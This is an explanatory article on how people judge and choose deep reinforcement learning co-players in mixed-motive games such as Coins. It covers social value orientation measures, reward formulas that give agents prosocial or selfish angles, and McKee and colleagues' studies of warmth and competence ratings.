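# How people choose among deep reinforcement learning co-players in mixed-motive games

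## What does it mean to choose a partner in a mixed-motive game?

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two people haggling over a house are playing one, since both want a sale but disagree about the price. Over the past decade, researchers have built computer agents that learn such games by trial and error, and some researchers have had people play with the trained agents. After playing with an agent for a minute or two, a person usually has an opinion of it and may not want to play with it again.

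The main study of these opinions is *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), a conference paper later published in a journal version (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2024). Across three experiments, 501 people played a game named Coins with trained agents as their co-players (a co-player is the other participant in a game). The researchers found that people's impressions of the agents predicted which agent they preferred better than the points they had earned with each one.

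### Partners, opponents and the cases in between

The term "mixed-motive game" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) remarked that English has "partners" for people with the same interests and "opponents" for people with contrary ones, but no good word for people who are both at once. He also distinguished types of two-player games by plotting every possible outcome as a point on a chart, with one player's payoff on each axis. In a game of pure conflict, the points all lie on a falling line, because whatever one player gains the other loses. In a game of common interest, they lie on a rising line. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of outcomes between which the players gain or lose together, and at least one pair between which one gains at the other's expense. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) website,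 Schelling pointed out that almost all decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests.

A social dilemma is a harsher kind of mixed-motive game. In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) defines it as a game in which each person gets a higher payoff from the selfish choice whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all choose selfishly. One of his examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, during which the city asks residents to leave their cars at home. Each resident is better off driving, because one more car makes a negligible difference to the air and a resident who cycles instead still breathes everyone else's exhaust, but they would all be better off if nobody drove.

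In some mixed-motive games, however, neither player can profit by ignoring the other. Schelling imagined two travellers on separate trains who both win a prize if they get off at the same station, though one traveller's prize is largest at one station and the other's at another.

Most experiments that pair people with trained agents have used games without such disagreement. In Overcooked, a simplified video game, two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and deliver it. The game remains a standard benchmark for human–AI cooperation, according to *NestRL* (2026). McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, used a version in which both chefs earn the same reward for every dish, whoever carried it. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and use a limited supply of hints to lay out a shared set in numbered order.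 *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes Hanabi as a cornerstone of recent work on coordination.

These games are hard because the players have to coordinate. The chefs may get in each other's way, though neither has any reason to. They share one score, so an agent that does well for itself also does well for the person, and we would expect people to like the agents they score well with. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) found roughly this when 66 people each worked with three AI partners and then ranked them. The agent with the highest average score (476 points, against 370 and 356 for the others) was ranked first by 48 people.

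When players' interests diverge, it matters whose score is reported. McKee and colleagues use "score" to mean the participant's own points in a round with an agent, not the agent's. An agent can play very well by its own measure and still leave the participant with a negative score.

### The rules of Coins

McKee and colleagues used Coins, a game that had already been used to test cooperation between artificial agents. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) was among the early papers to use it. Two players of different colours move around a small grid. At each step, a player can stand still or move one cell up, down, left or right, and a player collects a coin by stepping onto it. Coins appear at random, and each is equally likely to match either player's colour. In the rounds with people, the grid was 11 by 11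 cells and a round lasted 300 steps, or one minute. Each cell had a 0.0005 chance of producing a new coin at each step, which comes to about 18 coins a round.

Under the original rules, a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, and the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. McKee and colleagues used these rules in their first experiment. People react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so the researchers added 2 to every payoff in the later experiments to remove the negative numbers.

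| Coin picked up | Original rules: collector | Original rules: other player | Shifted rules: collector | Shifted rules: other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the collector's colour | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Matches the other player's colour | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

After the shift, nobody can lose points, but the conflict remains, at least over a coin that one of the two players will take in any case. Suppose a red coin lies between the players Red and Blue. Under the original rules, if Red takes it, Red gets 1 and Blue gets 0; if Blue takes it, Blue gets 1 and Red gets −2. Taking the coin before Red does therefore earns Blue 1 more point and leaves Red 3 points worse off. Under the shifted rules, if Red takes it, Red gets 3 and Blue gets 2; if Blue takes it, Blue gets 3 and Red gets 0, so the differences are the same.

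The same holds over a whole round. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for artificial agents, calls a player that takes only coins of its own colour a "cooperator" and one that takes every coin it can a "defector". An example round has ten red coins and ten blue ones. The players collect all twenty between them and split evenly any colour that both collect.

| Rules | Both cooperate | Blue defects, Red cooperates | Both defect |
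|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 each | Blue 15, Red −5 | 0 each |
| Shifted | 50 each | Blue 55, Red 35 | 40 each |

Both of Dawes's conditions hold in either row. Defecting earns Blue 5 extra points whether Red cooperates or defects, but when both defect, each scores 10 points less than if both had cooperated. (The zero under the original rules is a known feature of the game. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library that includes Coins, gives 0 as the expected reward when both players ignore colour.) Coins also passes Schelling's test, since both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and Blue's switch from cooperating to defecting helps Blue and hurts Red.

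Every figure in the shifted row is 40 higher than the one above it, 2 points for each of twenty coins. McKee and colleagues argue that the shift preserves the dilemma because all payoffs rise by the same amount. This is true if the players collect the same number of coins however they behave, but in a real round they may not. If a red coin appears too late for Red to reach it, then under the original rules Blue earns 1 by taking it and Red loses 2, so their joint total falls by 1. Under the shifted rules Blue earns 3 and Red loses nothing, so the joint total rises by 3. That is less than the 5 they would have gained if Red had taken the coin, but more than the 0 they would have gained if nobody had. The shifted game is therefore milder, because taking a coin that its owner would have missed no longer does any damage, although taking one that its owner was about to reach does as much as before.

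The shift also makes having a co-player more valuable. Each time a co-player picks up a coin of its own colour, the person gets 2 points for doing nothing. A person playing alone doesn't get those points. The participants who had to decide whether to keep their agent were playing under the shifted rules.

### How the co-player learns, and when it stops

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each available action. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward over time become more likely. The learning is "deep" when a neural network with many layers represents the policy. Such an agent can play Coins from an image of the room around it, without being told what a coin is.

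An agent learning a two-player game needs a partner to practise with. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, defines self-play as training in which an agent plays with copies or past versions of itself. McKee and colleagues trained their agents this way for 50 million steps, without any human players.

The reward used to train an agent can differ from the agent's own points in the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one set of policies on each player's own points and another on the two players' points added together. McKee and colleagues trained some agents on only their own points and others on the co-player's points as well. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight someone gives to another's outcome relative to their own.

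When a person meets the agent, its training is normally over. *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an experiment in which people trained agents by playing with them, describes the agents as "frozen during testing". A frozen agent can still react. The network that McKee and colleagues used has a memory, so what happened earlier in a round can affect what the agent does later in it. But an agent that has annoyed someone by taking their coins will use the same policy in the next round. One round is therefore fair evidence about the next, and it is sensible to ask whether to play again.

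### Impressions and choices

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the classic social dilemma, a player chooses once between two actions labeled as cooperating and defecting. Actions in Coins have no such labels, so an onlooker has to infer from a minute of movement what the other player is trying to do and how well it is doing it. Psychologists have long held that people judge strangers on two similar dimensions, which they call warmth and competence.

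Warmth is the perceived goodness of another's intentions towards oneself or others. A red participant who sees the blue agent walk past a nearby red coin to fetch a blue one further away may well conclude that the agent means no harm. Competence is another's perceived ability to carry out their intentions. An agent looks competent if it heads straight for each coin, but not if it hesitates in the middle of the room. The two judgements can differ. An agent that collects every coin in sight, including red ones, may seem very competent but not at all warm to the red participant. McKee and colleagues had participants rate how "warm" and "well-intentioned", and how "competent" and "intelligent", each agent was. These ratings measure participants' impressions of an agent, which may not match how its designers built it.

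Preferences can also be either stated or revealed. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. In two of the experiments, participants played a round with one agent and then a round with another, and marked on a five-point scale which they preferred. Their answers had no consequences for them, and people sometimes tell researchers what they think the researchers hope to hear. A revealed preference is inferred from a choice that has consequences for the chooser. In the remaining experiment, participants played one round with a single agent. They then learned that there would be another round, chose whether to play it with the same agent or alone, and played the round they had chosen.

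That offer is a narrow example of partner choice, the power to accept, refuse, keep or leave a partner. Participants could not swap their agent for a different one, so refusing it showed only that they preferred to play alone. Biologists and economists also use the term for settings where individuals can choose among several partners.

Even when people score well with an agent, its designer has two reasons to care whether they would choose to play with it again. The first is that people can often refuse to use an agent. McKee and colleagues treat the choice to play again as a stand-in for the decision to adopt an AI system, and an agent that people avoid does them no good, however many points it could have earned them. The second is that a score may leave out things people value. McDonald and Gonzalez argue that people care about the experience as well as the result, and note that little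 research has examined how much performance people would give up for a partner they like better.

Outside grid-world games, too, people's impressions of a machine seem to affect how far they will rely on it. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026) had 400 US residents play a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to hand over and the other decides how much to give back. Participants trusted AI agents less than they trusted humans, especially when the agent came across as low in warmth.

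## How is social value orientation measured in people and written into an agent's reward?

McKee and colleagues trained their selfish and prosocial agents for Coins with the same algorithm and kind of network. The agents differed only in their social value orientation (SVO), a number written as an angle. Psychologists calculate a person's SVO angle from how they divide money or points between themselves and someone else.

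### From choices to an angle

A person's behaviour in a social dilemma is poor evidence of how much they care about the other player. Someone may defect out of selfishness, or because they expect the other player to defect. In 1968, the psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock avoided this problem by letting one person decide what both people received, so the choice didn't depend on what the chooser expected the other person to do.

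Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, give an example from a social value orientation questionnaire. Respondents choose one of three options: 500 points for each person; 560 for themselves and 300 for the other; or 490 for themselves and 90 for the other. Psychologists call these choices prosocial, individualistic and competitive, respectively. The competitive option gives respondents the fewest points, so the only reason to choose it is to finish 400 points ahead of the other person.

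In 1973, Donald Griesinger and James Livingston replaced the categories with a continuous scale. They plotted every possible division as a point on a chart, with the chooser's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. An orientation is a direction on this chart. At 0° a person cares only about their own payoff, at 45° they value both payoffs equally, and at 90° they care only about the other's. At −45° they value the other person's loss as much as their own gain.

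The ring measure, which Wim Liebrand and McClintock published in a computerised form in 1988, turns this chart into a test. Respondents make 24 choices, each between two neighbouring points on a circle around the chart's centre. A reference page on the test, *Ring Measure of Social Values*, gives a sample choice between $14.50 for the respondent and −$3.90 for the other person, and $13.00 for the respondent and −$7.00 for the other person. The second option costs the respondent $1.50 and the other person $3.10, but it widens the gap from $18.40 to $20.00, so only a competitive respondent would take it. Adding the 24 chosen points as arrows from the centre gives a single arrow, whose direction is the person's SVO and whose length shows how consistent the choices were.

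Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a shorter test, the slider measure. It has six main items, and in each the respondent picks a point on a line between two divisions. The six lines join up four divisions, each typical of one orientation: 50 for oneself and 100 for the other (altruistic), 85 each (prosocial), 100 and 50 (individualistic), and 85 and 15 (competitive). To score the test, a researcher averages what the respondent took and what they gave, subtracts 50 from each average, and computes

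SVO = arctan [(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)].

The table shows two imaginary respondents. One always maximizes their own points, and is generous only when that doesn't reduce them. The other always maximizes the combined total, and splits the points evenly when the total is fixed.

| Item | One end (self, other) | Other end (self, other) | Takes the most for self | Makes the total largest |
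|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 | 75, 75 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 |
| Average | | | 92.5, 55.8 | 80, 80 |

For the selfish respondent, subtracting 50 leaves 42.5 and 5.8, and the arctangent of 5.8/42.5 is 7.8°. For the other respondent, it leaves 30 and 30, which gives an angle of 45°.

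Murphy and colleagues class scores above 57.15° as altruistic, from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and below −12.04° as competitive. Each boundary is halfway between the closest scores that perfectly consistent people of neighbouring types can get. Because the six lines cover only part of the chart, a complete altruist scores 61.39° rather than 90°, and a complete competitor scores −16.26°.

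In their sample of students at a European university, about 59% of classifications were prosocial, 35% individualistic and 3% competitive. The most common score was 7.82°, the same as that of the selfish respondent above.

The angle does not distinguish prosocial people who want the largest total from those who want equal shares. On most of the six main items, both aims lead to the same answer, so Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items on which the aims conflict. Of 79 consistently prosocial respondents, 54% were closer to wanting equality and 45% closer to wanting the largest total.

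### How stable the score is, and what it predicts

When 46 students took the slider test twice, a week apart, their two scores had a correlation of 0.915. For the ring measure, the correlation over two weeks was only 0.599. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, gave the slider test every month for six months to 495 people from a representative Dutch panel. Correlations between months were lower than in the one-week study, ranging from 0.66 to 0.84. Among the 230 people who answered every time, a little over half of the month-to-month changes were smaller than 1°, but about 7% were larger than 13.6°. The researchers advise against sorting people into categories, since a small change in angle can move someone from one category to another.

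The score predicts cooperation, though weakly. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30, so SVO accounts for about 9% of the variation in cooperation. The correlation was 0.39 in studies that did not pay participants according to their choices and 0.23 in those that did. It was somewhat higher in games where people give to others (0.29) than in games where they take from a common stock (0.22). Murphy and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.239 between the slider measure's angle and cooperation among 100 people who played a single Prisoner's Dilemma for possible cash.

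The link between SVO and cooperation is weak partly because people in a game also act on what they expect from the other player, which SVO tests leave out by design. In a later meta-analysis, Pletzer and colleagues found that prosocial people expect more cooperation from others than individualists and competitors do, and that this expectation explains part of the link. Even individualists and competitors were more likely to cooperate when they expected their partner to.

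### Two reward formulas

To give an agent an orientation, a researcher changes the reward that the agent learns from. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, began by defining a reward angle, the arctangent of the other players' average reward divided by the agent's own. If everyone gets the same positive reward, the angle is 45°. If the agent gets something and the others get nothing, it is 0°. The researchers chose a target angle for each agent and subtracted a penalty for missing it:

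U = r_self − w × |target angle − reward angle|.

Here U is the number the agent learns to maximise, r_self is its reward in the game, and w is the weight on the penalty.

For the agents that people played with in Coins, McKee and colleagues replaced the penalty with a projection:

U = r_self cos θ + r_others sin θ.

The two rewards are the coordinates of a point on Griesinger and Livingston's chart, and U is how far that point lies along a line drawn at the angle θ. At 0°, the agent learns only from its own reward. At 45°, both rewards have a weight of 0.71, so the agent learns to maximize their total. At 90°, it learns only from the other reward.

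The next table compares the formulas for an agent set to 45° with one other player.

| Agent's reward, other's reward | Reward angle | U with the penalty | U with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 45° | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 0° | 1 − w × 45° | 0.71 |
| 1, 3 | 71.6° | 1 − w × 26.6° | 2.83 |
| 10, 0 | 0° | 10 − w × 45° | 7.07 |

The second and fourth rows show how the formulas respond to reward size. Multiplying both rewards by ten leaves the reward angle and the penalty unchanged, while the agent's own reward grows tenfold. The penalty may therefore hardly matter in a game with large rewards, and may outweigh everything else in a game with small ones. The researchers had to look for a suitable w in each game, and settled on 0.2 in one and 0.1 in the other. The projection has no such weight. If every reward is ten times larger, U is too, and the best course of action stays the same.

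The third row shows that the two formulas define "prosocial" differently. When the other player's reward rises from 1 to 3 while the agent's own reward stays the same, the projection gives a higher U, but the penalty formula gives a lower one because the rewards are no longer equal. A 45° agent is therefore closer to people who want equal shares under the penalty formula, and to people who want the largest total under the projection. The formulas also differ for selfish agents. A 0° agent gains nothing from depriving others under the projection, but the penalty formula lowers its U whenever it and the others both earn a positive reward, so it does slightly better if the others get nothing.

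### The projection in Coins

In the original rules of Coins, a player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, and the other player loses 2 points if the coin is mismatching. The agent's reward is therefore cos θ for a matching coin and cos θ − 2 sin θ for a mismatching one.

| θ | Matching coin | Mismatching coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | +1 |
| 15° | +0.97 | +0.45 |
| 26.6° | +0.89 | 0 |
| 45° | +0.71 | −0.71 |
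| 90° | 0 | −2 |

At 0°, a coin's colour makes no difference to the agent's reward. As θ rises, mismatching coins lose value faster than matching ones. A mismatching coin is worth zero when tan θ = 1/2, at about 26.6°, and above that angle taking one lowers the agent's reward.

The table compares taking each coin with leaving it on the floor. But when the other player takes a coin of their own colour, they earn 1 point, which is worth sin θ to the agent. If the other player is about to reach such a coin, the agent does better to leave it when sin θ is larger than cos θ − 2 sin θ, which is true above about 18.4°, where tan θ = 1/3. An agent at 20° would therefore gain by taking a coin of the other player's colour that would otherwise stay on the floor, but lose by taking one that the other player was about to reach.

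McKee and colleagues chose angles of 0° and 45°, both far from these thresholds, and the agents learned to behave as the calculation predicted. When each agent trained with copies of itself, the selfish (0°) agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid those of the other colour, and their joint score stayed around zero. The prosocial (45°) agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and their joint score rose markedly.

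Rescaling the rewards does not change which actions the projection favors, but shifting their zero point can. Under the shifted rules, which add 2 to every payoff, a mismatching coin would be worth +2.12 to a 45° agent. The agent would still do better to leave the coin for an owner who was going to collect it (+3.54), but it would have a reason to pick up coins that the owner was going to miss. The selfish agents' joint score of about zero shows that they were trained under the original rules, since picking up coins under the shifted rules can only add points.

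### Mixed populations in two harder games

In Coins, a single pickup is enough to tell a selfish act from a considerate one. The 2020 experiments used two five-player games in which the harm from selfishness builds up over time. In HarvestPatch, players earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow in patches and grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so eating the last apple in a patch destroys it permanently. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and players can't pick apples while they are away cleaning it. In both games, a player can also fire a beam, losing 1 point and making the target lose 50.

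The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each round. In some populations every agent had the same target angle: 0°, 45° or 90°. In others the angles varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table gives the average total reward of a group and a measure of equality from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

| Population | HarvestPatch: reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: reward | Cleanup: equality |
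|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists earned a high total reward, but a few agents received most of it. Every agent's target was for others to have all the reward, but some agents still had to receive it. Most learned to serve the group, while a few specialised in eating the apples, against their own target angle. The mixed populations with an average angle of 75° shared their rewards much more evenly, and in Cleanup they also earned over three times as much as the pure altruists.

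McKee and colleagues concluded from this that mixing orientations produces agents with more generally useful policies. They compared the median agent's reward, which a few rich agents can't inflate. It was 27.8 in mixed populations against 15.8 in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. The comparison is not quite fair, because the populations differed in average angle as well as variety. The researchers trained both a uniform and a mixed version only at 45°. At that angle, mixing raised the total reward in HarvestPatch from 666 to 764, with a standard deviation of 236 among the mixed populations, and neither version earned more than a few points in Cleanup. The large gains come from comparing a mixed 75° population with a uniform 90° one. Without a uniform 75° population, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from variety and how much from agents still valuing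 their own apples.

Within a mixed population, the angle affected behaviour in the expected direction. The researchers examined one successful population in each game, both with an average angle of 75°. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which stopped them from stripping a patch together. In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more pollution and left for the river while there were still apples to pick.

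An angle's effect depends on the game. An angle of 45° was enough to stop agents from taking each other's coins in Coins, but a population with every agent at 45° earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The two experiments also used different formulas, so the game may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Other kinds of dilemma

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) used the projection formula in a wider range of games. Three were two-player games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator, but both do worst if both defect. In Stag Hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, but cooperating alone earns nothing, so defecting is the safe choice. Players walked around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens,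 and when one hit the other with a beam, the mix each carried determined their payoffs.

For each game, the researchers trained four agents together, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. For comparison, they trained another four on their own rewards alone. The agents trained only on their own rewards carried similar mixes of tokens, while those with different angles behaved differently from one another in all three games. Agents with different angles also behaved differently in a five-player game about eating mushrooms, where the researchers added a fifth agent at 90°. Agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that reward other players. Those with low or negative angles ate mainly the kind that rewards only the eater, and sometimes a kind that slightly reduces the eater's own reward and destroys other players' food.

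In a second stage, a new, purely selfish agent learned to play against these trained agents and then met unfamiliar partners. Practising with varied partners helped slightly in Stag Hunt, where the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. It scored 0.876 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.856 for an agent that had practised with selfish partners. It also did slightly better in the mushroom game (0.619 against 0.612), but the agent that had practised with selfish partners did better in Chicken (0.745 against 0.696) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.777 against 0.738). These scores are for selfish agents, so they do not measure how well an agent with a prosocial angle does with unfamiliar partners.

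In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agent learned to defect against everyone. Madhushani and colleagues attribute this to its practice partners, each of which either always cooperated or always defected, so that defecting was the best reply to all of them. The projection formula suggests why the partners never varied their choice. In this version of the game, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. In a single encounter, an agent does better to cooperate with a defector if tan θ is above 1/4 (14°), and with a cooperator if tan θ is above 2/3 (33.7°). The four partners had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, so the first two did better to defect and the last two to cooperate, whatever the other player did.

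### A person's orientation and an agent's

Researchers estimate a person's angle from choices the person has already made, but they set an agent's angle before training, as a parameter in its reward formula. An agent's 45° is therefore not a measure of personality, even though the two angles share a name and a chart.

Slider scores also do not match the θ in the projection formula. A person who maximised the formula exactly would always pick one end of each line on the slider test, except where both ends were equally good. A calculation over the six items shows that every θ from just above 0° to about 22° would give the same score, 7.8°. The score would be 37.1° for θ from about 23° to 45°, 52.9° from 45° to about 67°, and 61.4° above that. Someone who scores 7.8° may therefore give other people's payoffs no weight at all or up to two fifths as much weight as their own.

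People also adjust how much they care about someone according to who it is. The tests don't measure this, because the recipient is an anonymous stranger. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference*, studied how people's preferences change once they learn about the other person's intentions or past behaviour. Neither reward formula has a term for such changes. If a co-player in Coins grabs every coin in reach, the co-player's points keep the same weight in a 45° agent's reward, and taking one of the co-player's coins in return is still worth −0.71. An agent might learn to retaliate if that made its partner behave better later. But a prosocial agent that trains only with copies of itself soon has partners that leave its coins alone, so it has little opportunity to learn how to respond to a partner that takes them.

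The angle affects an agent's policy only through the reward the agent receives during training. In the two populations that McKee and colleagues examined in 2020, agents with higher targets had higher reward angles, but agents generally acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. The altruists that specialised in eating apples strayed much further from their targets. Once training stops, the reward formula has no further effect. A 45° agent trained in Coins has learned to walk around coins of the other colour because doing so increased its reward during training. If someone changed the rules so that taking those coins helped the other player, the agent would probably keep avoiding them without further training.

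## What happened when people played Coins with four trained agents?

McKee and colleagues wanted to know whether people's impressions of an agent would predict whether they liked playing with it, so they needed agents that seemed warm or cold, and competent or incompetent, in every combination. They varied warmth with the SVO angle, since a 0° agent takes any coin it can reach and a 45° agent leaves the participant's coins alone. To vary competence, they made half of the agents clumsy.

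### Four agents from two settings

The agents learned through advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a neural network with two outputs. The "actor" is the agent's policy, and the "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it leads to less.

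Training rounds lasted 500 steps. Rooms varied at random between 10 and 15 cells in width and depth, and the players' colours changed from round to round, so an agent could not succeed by memorising one room or by always heading for red coins. Participants later played in an 11-by-11 room, which was within this training range.

To make an agent clumsy, McKee and colleagues gave it a "trembling hand", which replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one at a fixed probability. (The term comes from game theory, where Reinhard Selten used it in the 1970s for players who occasionally move by mistake.) The probability was 0 for "steady" agents and 0.5 for "trembling" ones. If the random action is equally likely to be any of the five available, it will sometimes match the agent's choice, so a trembling agent carries out its choice 60% of the time. The researchers added the tremble only after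 training, so the agents never learned to compensate for it.

They also tested the agents with trembles of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where an agent with a tremble of 1 moves entirely at random. Both selfish and prosocial agents collected fewer coins as the tremble increased. Prosocial agents also became worse at avoiding the other player's coins, presumably because a random step can land on one, so trembling makes them slightly harmful. It should make selfish agents less harmful, because they reach fewer of the other player's coins.

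The four agents combined two angles with two levels of trembling. The researchers predicted that the angle would determine how warm an agent seemed, and that the level of trembling would determine how competent it seemed.

### Three studies

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Their average age was 33, and there were about as many women as men. The table compares the three studies.

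| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Payoffs in Coins | Original | Shifted | Shifted |
| Agents each participant met | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| One-minute rounds | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Type of preference | Stated | Stated | Revealed |
| Options | One agent or another | One agent or another | Same agent or playing alone |
| Base pay | $2.50 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| Average bonus | $7.43 | $6.77 | $1.25 |
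| Average duration | 22.4 minutes | 23.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

Everyone began by practising alone in a small room, where the practice ended once they had collected five coins or five minutes had passed.

In Studies 1 and 2, participants then played with the agents in pairs, one round with "co-player A" followed by one with "co-player B". Four agents make six possible pairs, so each participant played 12 rounds and met each agent three times. An agent kept the same colour throughout a session so the participant could recognise it. The researchers assigned the colours at random for each participant, so that no agent could benefit from a more likeable colour.

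After every round, participants rated the agent they had just played with. After every second round, they also rated their preference between the last two agents on a scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", with "no preference" in the middle. Each participant stated six preferences, for a total of 606 in Study 1 and 594 in Study 2.

Each point a participant scored added 10 cents to their bonus in Study 1 and 2 cents in Study 2, where the shifted payoffs made points easier to earn. Scores averaged 27.3 points higher in Study 2. The shift adds 2 points per coin, so if people and agents played much as they did in Study 1, together they collected about 14 of the roughly 18 coins that appeared in a round.

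In Study 3, each participant played with one randomly assigned agent, so there were probably about 75 people per agent. Participants rated the agent after the first round, before they learned that they would have to choose between keeping it and playing alone. McKee and colleagues gave each person only one agent because they worried that the order of several agents would influence the choice, and that tired participants would choose carelessly. They also argue that paying participants for their points makes them less likely to choose what they think the researchers want.

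The conference paper describes the studies as changing one variable at a time. That is true from Study 1 to Study 2, except that the bonus rate also changed. But in Study 3, participants made a choice instead of stating a preference, they had seen one agent instead of four, and the alternative was playing alone instead of with another agent. Any of these changes could explain a difference in results between Study 2 and Study 3.

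### How the agents came across

The four ratings ("warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent") ran from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The researchers averaged the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score.

Averaging makes sense only if the two items measure nearly the same thing. The researchers checked this with the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a two-item average as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the items. Across the three studies, the reliability was 0.93, 0.92 and 0.85 for warmth and 0.92, 0.91 and 0.86 for competence. The warmth figures correspond to correlations of 0.74 to 0.87 between "warm" and "well-intentioned", so people evidently made little distinction between the two words.

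They were also fairly consistent from one round to the next. The intraclass correlation measures how similar someone's ratings of the same agent were over its three rounds, from 0 (no more similar than ratings of different agents) to 1 (identical). In Study 2 it was 0.70 for "warm", 0.68 for "well-intentioned", 0.53 for "competent" and 0.51 for "intelligent". The figures for Study 1 were similar. (For "well-intentioned", McKee and colleagues report 0.77 with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.73, so there must be a misprint in one or the other.)

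Both settings had the predicted effects. The table gives average ratings from the two studies with shifted payoffs.

| | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth of selfish agents | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Warmth of prosocial agents | 3.48 | 3.14 |
| Competence of trembling agents | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Competence of steady agents | 3.49 | 3.75 |

On average, participants found the selfish agents less than "slightly" warm and the prosocial agents between "somewhat" and "moderately" warm. In Study 1, they also rated the prosocial agents as much warmer, and they gave steady agents 3.53 for competence and trembling agents 3.00. They rated even an agent that moved at random half the time as "somewhat" competent. The four agents thus differed much more in warmth than in competence.

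The settings also had effects the researchers had not predicted. In Studies 1 and 2, participants rated selfish agents as more competent than prosocial ones (3.42 vs. 3.10, and 3.35 vs. 3.09). In Study 3, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Trembling also affected warmth ratings, and its effect depended on the agent's angle.

McKee and colleagues give average ratings for each setting, but one can estimate each agent's rating in Study 2 from their test statistics. Every participant met every agent equally often. In a balanced design like this, the ratio of two F statistics (which measure how large an effect is compared with the noise) equals the square of the ratio of the effects. The angle changed warmth by 1.69 points, with an F of 981.9. The interaction between angle and tremble had an F of 123.4, which gives an effect of 1.69 × √(123.4/981.9), or 0.60 points. On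 average, trembling agents scored 0.24 points higher for warmth than steady ones. Trembling therefore raised warmth by 0.84 points (0.24 + 0.60) for one type of agent and lowered it by 0.36 (0.24 − 0.60) for the other. The selfish agent must have been the one that gained, because warmth ratings were more spread out among steady agents than among trembling ones.

The same method gives approximate competence ratings, which could be off by about 0.1.

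| Agent in Study 2 | Warmth (estimated) | Competence (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, steady | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Selfish, trembling | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Prosocial, trembling | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Prosocial, steady | 3.7 | 3.4 |

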